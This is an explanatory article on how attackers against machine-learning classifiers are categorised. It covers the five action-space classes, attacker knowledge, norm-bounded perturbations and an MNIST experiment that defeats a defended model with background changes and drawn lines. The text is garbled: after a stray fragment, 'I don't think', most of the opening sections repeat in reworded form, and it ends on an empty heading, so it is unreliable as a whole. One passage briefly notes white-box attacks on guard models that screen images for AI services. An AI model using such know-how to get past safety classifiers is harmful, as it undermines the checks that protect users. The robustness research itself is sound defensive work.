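# What attackers may feed a machine-learning system: the classification from indistinguishable perturbations to unconstrained inputs

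## The 2018 classification of attackers by the inputs they may use

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an email, a photograph or a recording, and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", while a photo-sorting program may choose among a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are machine-learning models, which engineers fit to a large collection of labelled examples, the training data, instead of writing the rules by hand. They then count the model's errors on a separate collection, the test set. Every practical classifier makes mistakes on some inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

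Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took that definition from a blog post that one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written the year before. Many researchers use "adversarial example" more narrowly. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an input that somebody has "slightly perturbed", and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires that it still resemble a valid input to a human. The narrow usage goes back to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that a good image classifier could label a picture correctly and then mislabel a copy that people could not distinguish from it. That surprising result drew many people to the subject. A spammer who misspells the name of a drug has also designed an input to make a filter err, but the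 message need not resemble an innocent one. Both cases count under the broad definition, and they differ in which inputs each attacker is able and willing to submit.

The broad definition is not specific to machine learning. A hand-written rule can fail in the same way, and so can a guard fooled by a good disguise. Gilmer and colleagues still concentrate on learned models because companies put them into important products, and because these models may fail in ways that do not follow the patterns of human mistakes or ordinary software bugs. The error rate on a test set may not reveal these failures.

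### Two questions, five classes

Anyone who claims that a system is secure has to say which attackers it is secure against. Security researchers call this description of the attacker a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and points out that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The 2018 classification is mostly about capabilities, particularly the action space, which is the set of inputs the attacker is able and willing to submit. By then, well over fifty defence papers had assumed roughly the same attacker, one who makes a small change to a randomly drawn item, usually without much discussion of who that attacker might be.

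Gilmer and colleagues divide action spaces into five classes, based on whether the attacker chooses the starting input or is given it, and on what the attacker may then do to it.

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker gets a starting input at random and may change it only in ways that no human can detect. Think of someone who receives a stranger's holiday photo and shifts the shade of each pixel so little that the owner, with both versions side by side, finds no difference.
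- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the attacker again gets the starting input, but may change it as visibly as they like so long as its content survives. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the frame or put a thick border round it, because the audience only needs to follow the fight.
- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker may produce anything that a human would take for a real input. A television advertisement with a command for the voice assistant hidden in it has to sound like an advertisement if someone is sitting in the room.
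- *Content-constrained input*: the attacker may produce anything that carries a required content or payload. Spam has to deliver its offer, and a malicious program has to run.
- *Unconstrained input*: the attacker may produce anything. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold whatever he likes in front of its face-recognition camera.

If a content-preserving attack starts from an input showing a particular cat, the result must show that same cat, whereas the result of a content-constrained attack may show any cat.

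The classification has five classes. Some summaries omit the content-constrained class and list only indistinguishable changes, content-preserving changes, non-suspicious inputs and unconstrained inputs. The omitted class matters because it includes spam and malware, and spammers had been evading filters for decades before anyone wrote defences against tiny pixel changes. A reader of the shorter list would probably classify spam as "non-suspicious", which is wrong. Much spam is obvious to everyone who opens it, and the spammer can accept that if some recipients buy. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a plain-language blog post about the paper, covers all five classes but names two of them differently. It uses "content constraint" for what the paper calls content-preserving, and it puts spam and malware under "functional content constraint".

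### Why the classes do not form a ladder

It is tempting to read the five as rungs, each attacker freer than the last. Part of the list does work like that. Write X for the set of all possible inputs and fix one genuine starting input x₀ that already carries the payload. Let I(x₀) be the set of inputs that a human cannot tell from x₀, P(x₀) the set that keeps the content of x₀, C the set of all inputs that carry the payload, and N the set of all inputs that a human would take for real. Then

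I(x₀) ⊆ P(x₀) ⊆ C ⊆ X.

Gilmer and colleagues treat the first inclusion as an axiom. If nobody can tell the new version from the old one, the content must still be there. The second holds because x₀ carried the payload, so anything that keeps its content carries the payload too. The last holds because X contains every input. A version that nobody can tell from a genuine input looks genuine itself, so I(x₀) ⊆ N ⊆ X. But N neither contains nor lies inside either of the two sets in between, C and the set of inputs that carry the payload.

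Suppose the payload is a human-readable offer of half-price tablets that includes a phone number, and x₀ is a real pharmacy's newsletter that makes this offer.

| Message | in I(x₀) | in P(x₀) | in C | in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter, with one Latin letter swapped for an identical-looking Cyrillic one | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The newsletter in clashing colours, with random words scattered between the lines | no | yes | yes | no |
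| A chatty note from an invented acquaintance who recommends the tablets and gives the number | no | no | yes | yes |
| "H4LF PR1CE T4BLETS", the number, and nothing else | no | no | yes | no |
| A note saying that dinner has moved to eight o'clock | no | no | no | yes |
| A page of random characters | no | no | no | no |

The chatty note lies in both C and N. The shouted offer lies in C but not N, and the dinner note in N but not C, so the two sets overlap but neither contains the other. The clashing newsletter shows that an attacker can preserve all of the content and still arouse suspicion. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), which makes non-suspicion one of four constraints on altered text, gives a literary example. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the sense of Shakespeare's line, but a reader may suspect tampering because the first recorded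 use of "gonna" dates from 1806.

A guarantee that holds for one set of inputs also holds for every subset of it. A filter that catches every message in C therefore catches every doctored version of the newsletter, but a filter that catches every message in I(x₀) may miss nearly everything else in C. Neither C nor N contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not imply a guarantee for the other, and neither the spammer nor the maker of the innocent-sounding advertisement is the stronger attacker in general.

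The chain holds under two conditions. First, the payload must be something a human can perceive. If the payload is a working program, every reader may miss one altered byte that makes the program crash, so I(x₀) stays inside C only if "content" includes what the program does. Second, x₀ must be fixed. If the attacker may pick any starting input that carries the payload, the sets P(x₀) together fill the whole of C, so a content-preserving attacker with a free choice of starting input is a content-constrained one. Earlier spam researchers had already distinguished the spammer who wants to get some advertisement past the filter from the spammer who needs one particular message to arrive.

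### Goals, physical limits and the order of play

The five classes cover only the action space. A threat model also needs the attacker's goal, which is usually classed as targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a specific wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two labels, as in spam filtering, because only one label is wrong. Models with richer outputs allow more kinds of goals. Assion and colleagues, who had self-driving cars in mind, describe an attacker who wants to remove every pedestrian from the model's map of the street while keeping the rest of the map correct, and another who wants to shrink the pedestrians so that the car misjudges the distance. All these goals assume that the attacker needs a labelling error. Gilmer and colleagues warn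 that if there is an easier way to the same end, the adversarial-example game may be the wrong model of the threat.

Attackers in any class may also face physical limits. An attacker on the road cannot set individual pixel values and has to put an object where the car's camera will film it, in changing light and from changing angles. The thief with the stolen phone is unconstrained under the classification, because he doesn't have to convince a human or keep a payload working, but he still has to build a mask or a model head that the phone's sensors will accept.

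The defender gains a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. A reactive defence can adapt to attacks that have already appeared, while a proactive defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Any recipe for making adversarial examples that does not depend on the defender's model produces inputs with a stable statistical pattern, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. A recipe that uses the model's own parameters leaves no fixed pattern to learn. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published detectors of adversarial examples by attacking them after publication. This showed that the detectors failed as proactive defences, but Carlini and Wagner did not discuss whether the detectors might have had some use as reactive ones. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this episode.

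### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker knows only the model's answers to queries. A query-limited attacker gets a limited number of those answers. Assion and colleagues divide black-box attackers further by whether they see the model's probabilities for each label, only the final label, or no output at all. An attacker who sees no output has to build the attack without querying the target, typically by developing it on a substitute model.

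People who test defences usually assume the best-informed attacker. The habit comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and say that a defender may not rely on hiding the defence algorithm. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying. Fresh random numbers for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Another reason to test against the informed attacker is that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues even say there is "no justification"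 for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that defenders should assume little secrecy, but they quote an older warning from Ling Huang and colleagues that assuming an attacker has an unrealistic amount of information makes the analysis overly pessimistic. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a social media site that screens uploads for banned images. The attacker is unlikely to have the training data or the model, and the site may close the account at the first attempt, so a realistic analysis would allow only a handful of queries. They also worry that a defence focused on omniscient experts can fail to stop the many real attackers who have no expertise in machine learning and try things such as adding noise or distorting the image until something gets through.

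I don't think

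## The 2018 classification of attackers by the inputs they may use

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an email, a photograph or a recording, and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", while a photo-sorting program may choose among a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are machine-learning models, which engineers fit to a large collection of labelled examples, the training data, instead of writing rules by hand. The engineers then count the model's errors on a separate collection, the test set. Every practical classifier mislabels some inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to be mislabelled.

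Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took that definition from a blog post that one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written the year before. Many researchers use the phrase more narrowly. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a "slightly perturbed" input, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires it to still resemble a valid input to a human. The narrow usage goes back to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that a good image classifier could label a picture correctly and then mislabel a copy that looked identical to a person. This surprising result drew many people to the subject. But a spammer who misspells the name of a drug has also designed an input to make a filter err, and his message need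 not resemble any innocent message. Both cases count under the broad definition, and they differ in which inputs the attacker is able and willing to submit.

The broad definition also covers failures outside machine learning, such as those of a hand-written rule or a guard fooled by a good disguise. Gilmer and colleagues concentrate on learned models because companies put them into important products, and they may fail in ways that do not resemble human mistakes or ordinary software bugs. The error rate on a test set may not reveal those failures.

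### Two questions, five classes

Anyone who claims that a system is secure has to say against whom, in a statement that security researchers call a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without one, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The 2018 classification is mostly about capabilities, particularly the action space, which is the set of inputs the attacker is able and willing to submit. By 2018, well over fifty defence papers had assumed roughly the same attacker, one who makes a small change to a randomly drawn item, usually without much discussion of who the attacker might be.

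Gilmer and colleagues divide attackers' action spaces into five classes, based on whether the attacker chooses the starting input or is given it, and on what the attacker may then do to it.

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker gets a starting input at random and may change it only in ways that no human can detect. Think of someone who receives a stranger's holiday photo and shifts the shade of each pixel so little that the owner, with both versions side by side, finds no difference.
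- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the attacker again gets the starting input, but may change it as visibly as they like so long as its content survives. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the frame or put a thick border round it, because the audience only needs to follow the fight.
- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker may produce anything that a human would take for a real input. A television advertisement that hides a command for the voice assistant has to sound like an advertisement if someone is sitting in the room.
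- *Content-constrained input*: the attacker may produce anything that carries a required content or payload. Spam has to deliver its offer, and a malicious program has to run.
- *Unconstrained input*: the attacker may produce anything. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold whatever he likes in front of its face-recognition camera.

Under a content-preservation rule, an attacker who starts with an input showing a particular cat must produce one that still shows that cat, whereas under a content constraint the attacker may use an input showing any cat.

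A summary that lists only four classes, from indistinguishable changes through content-preserving and non-suspicious ones to no constraint at all, omits the content-constrained class. That class matters because it includes spam and malware, and spammers had been evading filters for decades before the surge in defences against tiny pixel changes. A reader of the short list would probably put spam under "non-suspicious", which is wrong because much of it is obvious to everyone who opens it, and the spammer can accept that if some recipients buy. The terms also vary between sources. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a plain-language blog post about the paper, covers all five classes, but it uses "content constraint" for what the paper calls content-preserving and puts spam and malware under "functional content constraint".

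### Why the classes do not form a ladder

It is tempting to read the five as rungs, each attacker freer than the last. Part of the list does work like that. Write X for the set of all possible inputs and fix one genuine starting input x₀ that already carries the payload. Let I(x₀) be the set of inputs that a human cannot tell from x₀, P(x₀) the set that keeps the content of x₀, C the set of all inputs that carry the payload, and N the set of all inputs that a human would take for real. Then

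I(x₀) ⊆ P(x₀) ⊆ C ⊆ X.

Gilmer and colleagues treat the first inclusion as an axiom, since a version that nobody can tell from the original must keep its content. The second holds because x₀ carries the payload, so anything that keeps its content carries the payload too. The last is true of any set of inputs. N is related by inclusion only to the two ends of this chain. A version that nobody can tell from a genuine input also looks genuine, so I(x₀) ⊆ N ⊆ X, but N neither contains C nor lies inside it.

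Suppose the payload is a human-readable offer of half-price tablets with a phone number, and x₀ is a real pharmacy's newsletter that makes this offer.

| Message | in I(x₀) | in P(x₀) | in C | in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter, with one Latin letter swapped for an identical-looking Cyrillic one | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The newsletter in clashing colours, with random words scattered between the lines | no | yes | yes | no |
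| A chatty note from an invented acquaintance who recommends the tablets and gives the number | no | no | yes | yes |
| "H4LF PR1CE T4BLETS", the number, and nothing else | no | no | yes | no |
| A note saying that dinner has moved to eight o'clock | no | no | no | yes |
| A page of random characters | no | no | no | no |

The chatty note is in both C and N. The shouted offer is only in C and the dinner note is only in N, so the two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. The clashing newsletter shows that an attacker can preserve the content perfectly and still arouse suspicion. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) makes non-suspicion one of four constraints on altered text and gives an example from Shakespeare. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the sense of the original line, but a reader may suspect tampering because "gonna" was first recorded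 in 1806, long after Shakespeare's death.

When one set of inputs contains another, a guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. A filter that catches every message in C also catches every doctored version of the newsletter, but one that catches every message in I(x₀) may miss nearly everything else in C. Neither C nor N contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not extend to the other, and neither the spammer nor the maker of the innocent-sounding advertisement is the stronger attacker in general.

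The chain assumes that a human can perceive the payload. If the payload is a working program, changing one byte may crash it without any reader noticing, so I(x₀) stays inside C only if "content" includes what the program does. The chain also assumes a fixed x₀. If the attacker can start from any input that carries the payload, the sets P(x₀) together make up all of C, so a content-preserving attacker is then the same as a content-constrained one.

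### Goals, physical limits and the order of play

The five classes cover only the action space. A threat model also needs the attacker's goal, which is usually classed as targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a specific wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels, as in spam filtering, but richer outputs allow more kinds of goal. Assion and colleagues, who wrote with self-driving cars in mind, describe an attacker who wants every pedestrian to vanish from the model's map of the street while the rest of the map stays unchanged, and another who wants the pedestrians to shrink so that the car misjudges the distance. These goals all assume that the attacker needs a labelling error. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if there is an easier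 way to achieve the same end, the adversarial-example game may be the wrong model of the threat.

Physical limits can apply to attackers in any of the classes. An attacker on the road cannot set individual pixel values and must instead put an object where the car's camera will film it, in changing light and from changing angles. The thief with the stolen phone is unconstrained under the classification because he does not have to convince a human or preserve a payload, but he still has to build something that the phone's sensors will accept.

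The defender gains a large advantage if the attacker has to go first. A proactive defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has yet tried, while a reactive defence may adapt to attacks that have already appeared. If a recipe for making adversarial examples does not depend on the defender's model, the inputs it produces have a stable statistical pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. Once the recipe uses the model's own parameters, there is no fixed pattern to learn. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published detectors of adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this episode, because the attacks showed that several of the detectors failed as proactive defences, but nobody had settled whether they were meant as reactive ones.

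### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker knows only the model's answers to queries. A query-limited attacker can make only a certain number of queries. Assion and colleagues divide black-box attackers further, according to whether they see the model's probabilities for each label, only the final label, or no output at all. An attacker who sees no output has to build the attack without access to the target, typically by developing it on a substitute model.

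People who test defences usually assume the best-informed attacker. This habit comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning: the defender may not rely on keeping the defence algorithm secret. A small secret is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying. Fresh random numbers for each input meet these conditions. A single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Another reason to test against the informed attacker is that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

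Gilmer and colleagues quote an older warning by Huang and colleagues that a threat model which gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information may be overly pessimistic. Their example is a social media site that screens uploads for banned images. The attacker may not realistically have the training data and the model, and the site might close the account at the first attempt, so it could be better to assume that the attacker can make only a few queries. They also worry that focusing on an omniscient expert can leave a system open to the many real attackers who have no expertise in machine learning and just try things, such as adding noise or distorting the image, until something gets through.

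The two positions are closer than they seem. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, and Carlini and colleagues expect a test of a specific spam detector, whose attacker has no direct access to the model, to look very different from a worst-case test of a car's vision system. Which assumptions are reasonable probably depends on what the defender controls. An operator cannot guarantee that the defence stays secret but can limit queries. Two recent papers justify their threat models in this way. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), which concerns attacks on guard models (classifiers that screen images for an AI service), gives the attacker white-box access because the developers of several such models have published the weights. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, gives the attacker a limited number of black-box queries, on the ground that this is realistic.

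### The observer

Three of the five classes depend on a human observer, who must fail to see the difference, recognise the content, or find nothing odd. The content-constrained class needs an observer only for some payloads, such as an advertisement that a human must be able to read, and not for others, such as a malicious program that only has to run. Gilmer and colleagues note that the observer need not be on the defender's side. People who watch a pirated boxing match are colluding with the attacker and will gladly accept a cropped picture, whereas a guard at a door opposes the attacker. When someone posts a compromising picture of an ex-partner on social media, the people who come across it are neutral, neither helping the attacker nor looking out for trickery.

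A non-suspicion constraint applies only while someone who would oppose the attack is watching. If the guards go home, or nobody is in the living room with the voice assistant, the same attack becomes unconstrained even though the model has not changed. Whether a change counts as indistinguishable also depends on how long the observer has to look, whether they have any reason to look closely, and what they already know. For example, a reader who doesn't know Shakespeare won't notice that "gonna" is out of place in his lines.

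### The 2024 formalisation

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), tried to put all five classes into one mathematical form. They borrowed the idea of a distinguisher from cryptography. This is a function D meant to return 0 for a benign input and 1 for an adversarial one. They want D to be "human-like", with the abilities of a person or of a real system that people have built. Each class has its own D, and the familiar numerical limits on pixel changes roughly approximate that D.

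In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game, the defender trains a model, and the attacker generates candidate inputs until one passes D′, which is whatever the attacker knows or guesses about D. The defender then applies the real D. If D returns 1, the attacker loses. Otherwise the model labels the input, and the attacker wins if the label is wrong (untargeted) or matches the chosen one (targeted). The game also specifies whether the attacker receives a starting input. Adversarial inputs are perfectly indistinguishable if D returns 1 on them exactly as often as on benign ones. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concede that this is too strict for practice, so they define a looser notion, stealth, which allows a gap between the two rates that shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the total number of inputs.

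The scheme fits some classes better than others. A D that returns 1 for anything adversarial describes a suspicious guard well, but not the boxing audience, who can see that somebody has tampered with the stream and do not care. It also has no obvious place for a payload, which is something the attacker requires, not something anybody detects. One could redefine D to return 1 when the payload is missing, but then it would no longer separate adversarial inputs from benign ones. The stand-ins are questionable too. In their worked example, Fenaux and Kerschbaum represent indistinguishability on images of handwritten digits by limiting the change to any pixel to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack they use comes from a paper that Gilmer and colleagues had listed among those whose changes are usually large enough to see.

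Fenaux and Kerschbaum's treatment of attacker knowledge is stronger. They sort what an attacker may know into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence, and they rank two pieces of information only when one lets the attacker work out the other. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute its scores for any input, and one with the scores can read off the label. Neither knowing the training data nor being able to query for labels lets the attacker work out the other, so the ranking forms a branching diagram rather than the usual single line from white-box to black-box.

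They then compared published untargeted, small-perturbation attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Against undefended models, attacks with access to the full parameters succeeded on 95.56% to 100% of pictures. An attack that saw only the final labels reached 99.49%. Attacks with no access to the target, but with its training data and training procedure, averaged 72.4%, 79.65% and 93.48% on models that already mislabelled about a quarter of the untouched pictures. So denying attackers access to the model gave it rather little protection. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one attack could shift every pixel slightly and another could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely. None of the researchers behind the no-access attacks had tried them on a defended model.

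## Small changes to a given picture in the laboratory

The small-perturbation attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared all belong to one laboratory game, which Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules. The defender first trains a model. The attacker then receives a random picture from the same source as the test set and may add a perturbation up to a fixed size. The attacker wins if the model mislabels the result. Many of the more than fifty defence papers that used this game never stated the rules, so Gilmer and colleagues had to infer them from the experiments.

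### The attacker's problem and the score

The attacker looks for the perturbation that harms the model most:

δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the starting picture, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its true label. δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Engineers make it small during training, and the attacker tries to make it large. "Arg max" means the δ that produces the largest loss, and δ_adv is the name for that δ. The size of δ is its p-norm,

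‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and ε is the limit on it. With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change dominates the sum, so the ∞-norm, or max-norm, is just the largest change to any pixel value. The 0-norm doesn't follow the formula and simply counts the values that have changed.

The usual score for a defence is

E[ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ], with (x, y) ∼ D

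where f(x + δ_adv) is the model's label for the altered picture, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. E is the average over pairs of pictures and labels from D, the distribution that the data come from. The score is therefore the fraction of pictures on which the attack ends in an error. Researchers call it "adversarial robustness", which is confusing because a higher value means a weaker defence. Most papers report the remaining accuracy instead, which is one minus this score. A picture that the model already mislabels counts as an error too, so an attacker can sometimes win without changing anything.

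A toy model classifies a picture of four grey pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It computes 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise. The true label is "cat". To lower the total as much as possible, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second and fourth, each by the full amount that the max-norm limit allows.

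| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 | cat |
| Worst case with ε = 6 | 94 | 126 | 74 | 66 | 4 | cat |
| Worst case with ε = 8 | 92 | 128 | 72 | 68 | −8 | dog |

The model is robust on this picture with a limit of 6, because no permitted change can alter the label, but not with a limit of 8.

In a deep network, the best direction to change one pixel depends on how the others change. Finding the exact worst-case change to a picture is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Attackers therefore approximate it by taking a small step that raises the loss, moving any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeating.

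A weak search makes a defence look strong because the model gets credit for every harmful perturbation the search missed. Three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye showed that a total of 18 defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein later tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that they measured lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and that the drop exceeded 30 percentage points in eight. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so this result points to a poor search.

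### Norms and human sight

Even an exact solution would cover only the perturbations that the norm allows, which are not the same as the ones people fail to see. For example, a row of six pixels crossing a dark post against a bright sky might have the values 255, 255, 20, 20, 255, 255. Shifting the picture right by one pixel changes the row to 255, 255, 255, 20, 20, 255. Hardly anyone would notice this in a full-size photograph, but two of the six values have changed by 235. The max-norm of the change is 235, about 29 times the larger limit in the example above. The 2-norm for this row alone is 332, whereas changing all six pixels by 8 would give a 2-norm of less than 20.

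Pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different. Raising every pixel of a 100-by-100 grey picture by 5 gives a 2-norm of 500, and so does raising only four pixels by 250. The first change makes the picture slightly brighter, while the second can put a white speck on a black coat. Gilmer and colleagues therefore think a larger ε would not solve the problem. At any given distance, some pictures are plainly different from the original, and others take a long time to tell apart from it.

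Conversely, a change with a small norm can alter what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges. In the lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Under the 1-norm, the closest pair was a 7 and a 9 that differed in only 91 pixels. The 0-norm, 1-norm and 2-norm all put such pairs closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The max-norm avoids this mistake, since it puts the two digits 0.996 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, but it does not avoid the error with the shifted post.

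*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which no p-norm could account for when people noticed a change to a picture. Participants looked at a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key that strengthened the change step by step until they could just notice it. If people judged by some p-norm, all the just-noticeable changes to one picture would have the same norm. A change that moves 288 colour values by the same amount a has a p-norm of a × 288^(1/p), so people would notice all such changes to one picture at the same a, whatever p is. But on the cat, the 42 participants who passed the attention checks noticed the change at a median of a = 37 when the 288 values lay around the eyes, and at a median of 62 when they were scattered at random.

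The 3-norm came closest to the participants' judgements, though it still varied a lot. Two standard measures of image difference and a distance based on the last hidden layer of a neural network also failed to match them. Sen and colleagues tested only three pictures, and their participants could go back to the original, which a real inspector may not have. Still, one mismatch is enough to refute a claim about all pictures. They also found that 27 of the 32 papers they surveyed used pixel norms, and that about half of those did so because other papers had. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people ranked pictures by similarity to an original, and their ranking differed from the 1-norm's.

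Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, had more success with LPIPS, a distance that compares how two pictures activate an image network at many layers instead of only the last. They showed online participants an original and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This correlation is between averages for groups of pictures, so LPIPS may still be wrong about any single picture.

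In the same experiment, participants called 7% of pairs different at a max-norm limit of 2 (out of 255), 11% at 4 and 39% at 8, compared with 4.1% of pairs that were identical. According to *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019), researchers typically allow 8 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and 0.3 on MNIST's scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 out of 255. So the standard rules forbid many changes that nobody would see but, at common limits, permit some that many people notice.

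### The missing attacker

The mismatch would still matter for security if some real attacker had to stay close to the original picture. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker needed an indistinguishable change, but found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps, because the attacker can deny the attack more easily or use it for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who cannot find a subtle change may succeed with a visible one, or with a different starting picture. They also knew of no applied work that used the standard rules to secure a real system.

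"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes its own scenarios as sketches, and five people's failure to find a real example of an attacker limited to imperceptible changes doesn't prove that none exists. But I think the burden of proof was on the defence papers, which claimed a security benefit and almost never discussed a real case at length. Their most common example was a subtly altered stop sign. Two less common ones look more promising at first, because the attacker starts from a particular object and has some reason to preserve its appearance.

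The first is a licence plate altered so that traffic cameras misread it. Mikhailov and Trusov had suggested that a driver could do this to avoid tickets, while keeping the plate similar to the original in case the police pulled the car over for another reason. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court. The misread number belongs either to nobody or to another driver, who has good reason to complain. Either way, a person will review the photograph and can read the true number. A driver would do better with something that also defeats human reviewers, such as a retractable cover, fake mud, or a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph. Modern Descartes counts the altered plate as a non-suspicious attack, which seems right to me. A police officer at the roadside has no untouched copy to compare, so the plate only has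 to look ordinary.

The second example is a bank cheque. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had suggested that an attacker could alter a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount than the one written on it. The subtler the change, the more clearly people can still see the smaller amount, and a bank teller who compares the cash machine's image with the transaction will reverse the payment. Traditional forgery also changes the amount people see, so the image and the transaction agree, and it needs no knowledge of machine learning.

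### The MNIST experiment

Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well a defence built for the standard rules would do against an attacker with a more realistic constraint. They chose the defence by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, then the best for MNIST. It used adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. Madry and colleagues trained against changes with a max-norm of up to 0.3, and by mid-2018 nobody had broken the defence within that limit despite many attempts.

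Gilmer and colleagues imagined a harasser trying to get past a social media filter for banned images with a picture that still clearly shows the victim. As a stand-in for this task, they required only that an altered digit still be recognisable as the same digit. They defined the foreground as every pixel within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7, which covers the strokes and a narrow margin around them. Their background attack could change all the other pixels in any way.

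The defence was 0% robust to this attack, so the score in the second formula was 1. The changes were very large in every norm. A norm limit large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, so a model that gave every picture within the limit the same label would get some of them wrong. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that better defences under the standard rules would probably not stop this attack.

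The second attack was even simpler. It drew a line at a random angle across the digit and tried another if the model still gave the right answer. The attacker needed no access to the model's parameters, design or training data. The median number of queries before an error was 6, so anyone with a drawing program could have done it.

Neither result was surprising, because Madry and colleagues had designed their defence for the max-norm limit, and Sharma and Chen had already fooled it with small changes under other norms. The experiment also involved only one defence and very simple pictures, whose background is easy to find by rule. An attacker with a photograph would probably have to mark the background by hand, which is not hard either. Still, the experiment shows that a solution to the small-perturbation problem does not automatically carry over to other attacks.

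### Attacks outside the norm limit after 2018

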